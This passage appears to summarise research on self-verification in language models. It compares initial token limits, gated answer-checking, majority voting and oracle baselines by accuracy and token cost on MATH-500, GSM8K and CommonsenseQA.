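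Raising the first limit to 8,192 tokens had much the same effect as selective checking. It gave 76.0% accuracy on MATH-500 with 28% fewer tokens, and it matched selective checking's accuracy on GSM8K with 178 fewer tokens per problem. Dip and colleagues recommend tuning the initial limit first, then adding selective checks where a user needs explicit verification or wants to limit harmful changes. A simpler gate without a language model scored 75.9% on MATH-500, almost as high as the best gate.

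An oracle that chose the same number of MATH-500 answers to check would have reached 77.7%, only 1.4 points more than the best gate. On CommonsenseQA, checking every answer caused more flips than fixes. Taking the most common of five sampled answers raised accuracy from 76.5% to 78.4% but used about five times as many tokens. An oracle that picked a correct answer whenever the samples contained one would have scored 85.2%, but luck could explain all of its 8.7-point gain over the original 76.5%. Each question has five options, so five random guesses would include at least one correct answer 67% of the time. On the questions the model first missed, that would add nearly 16 points.
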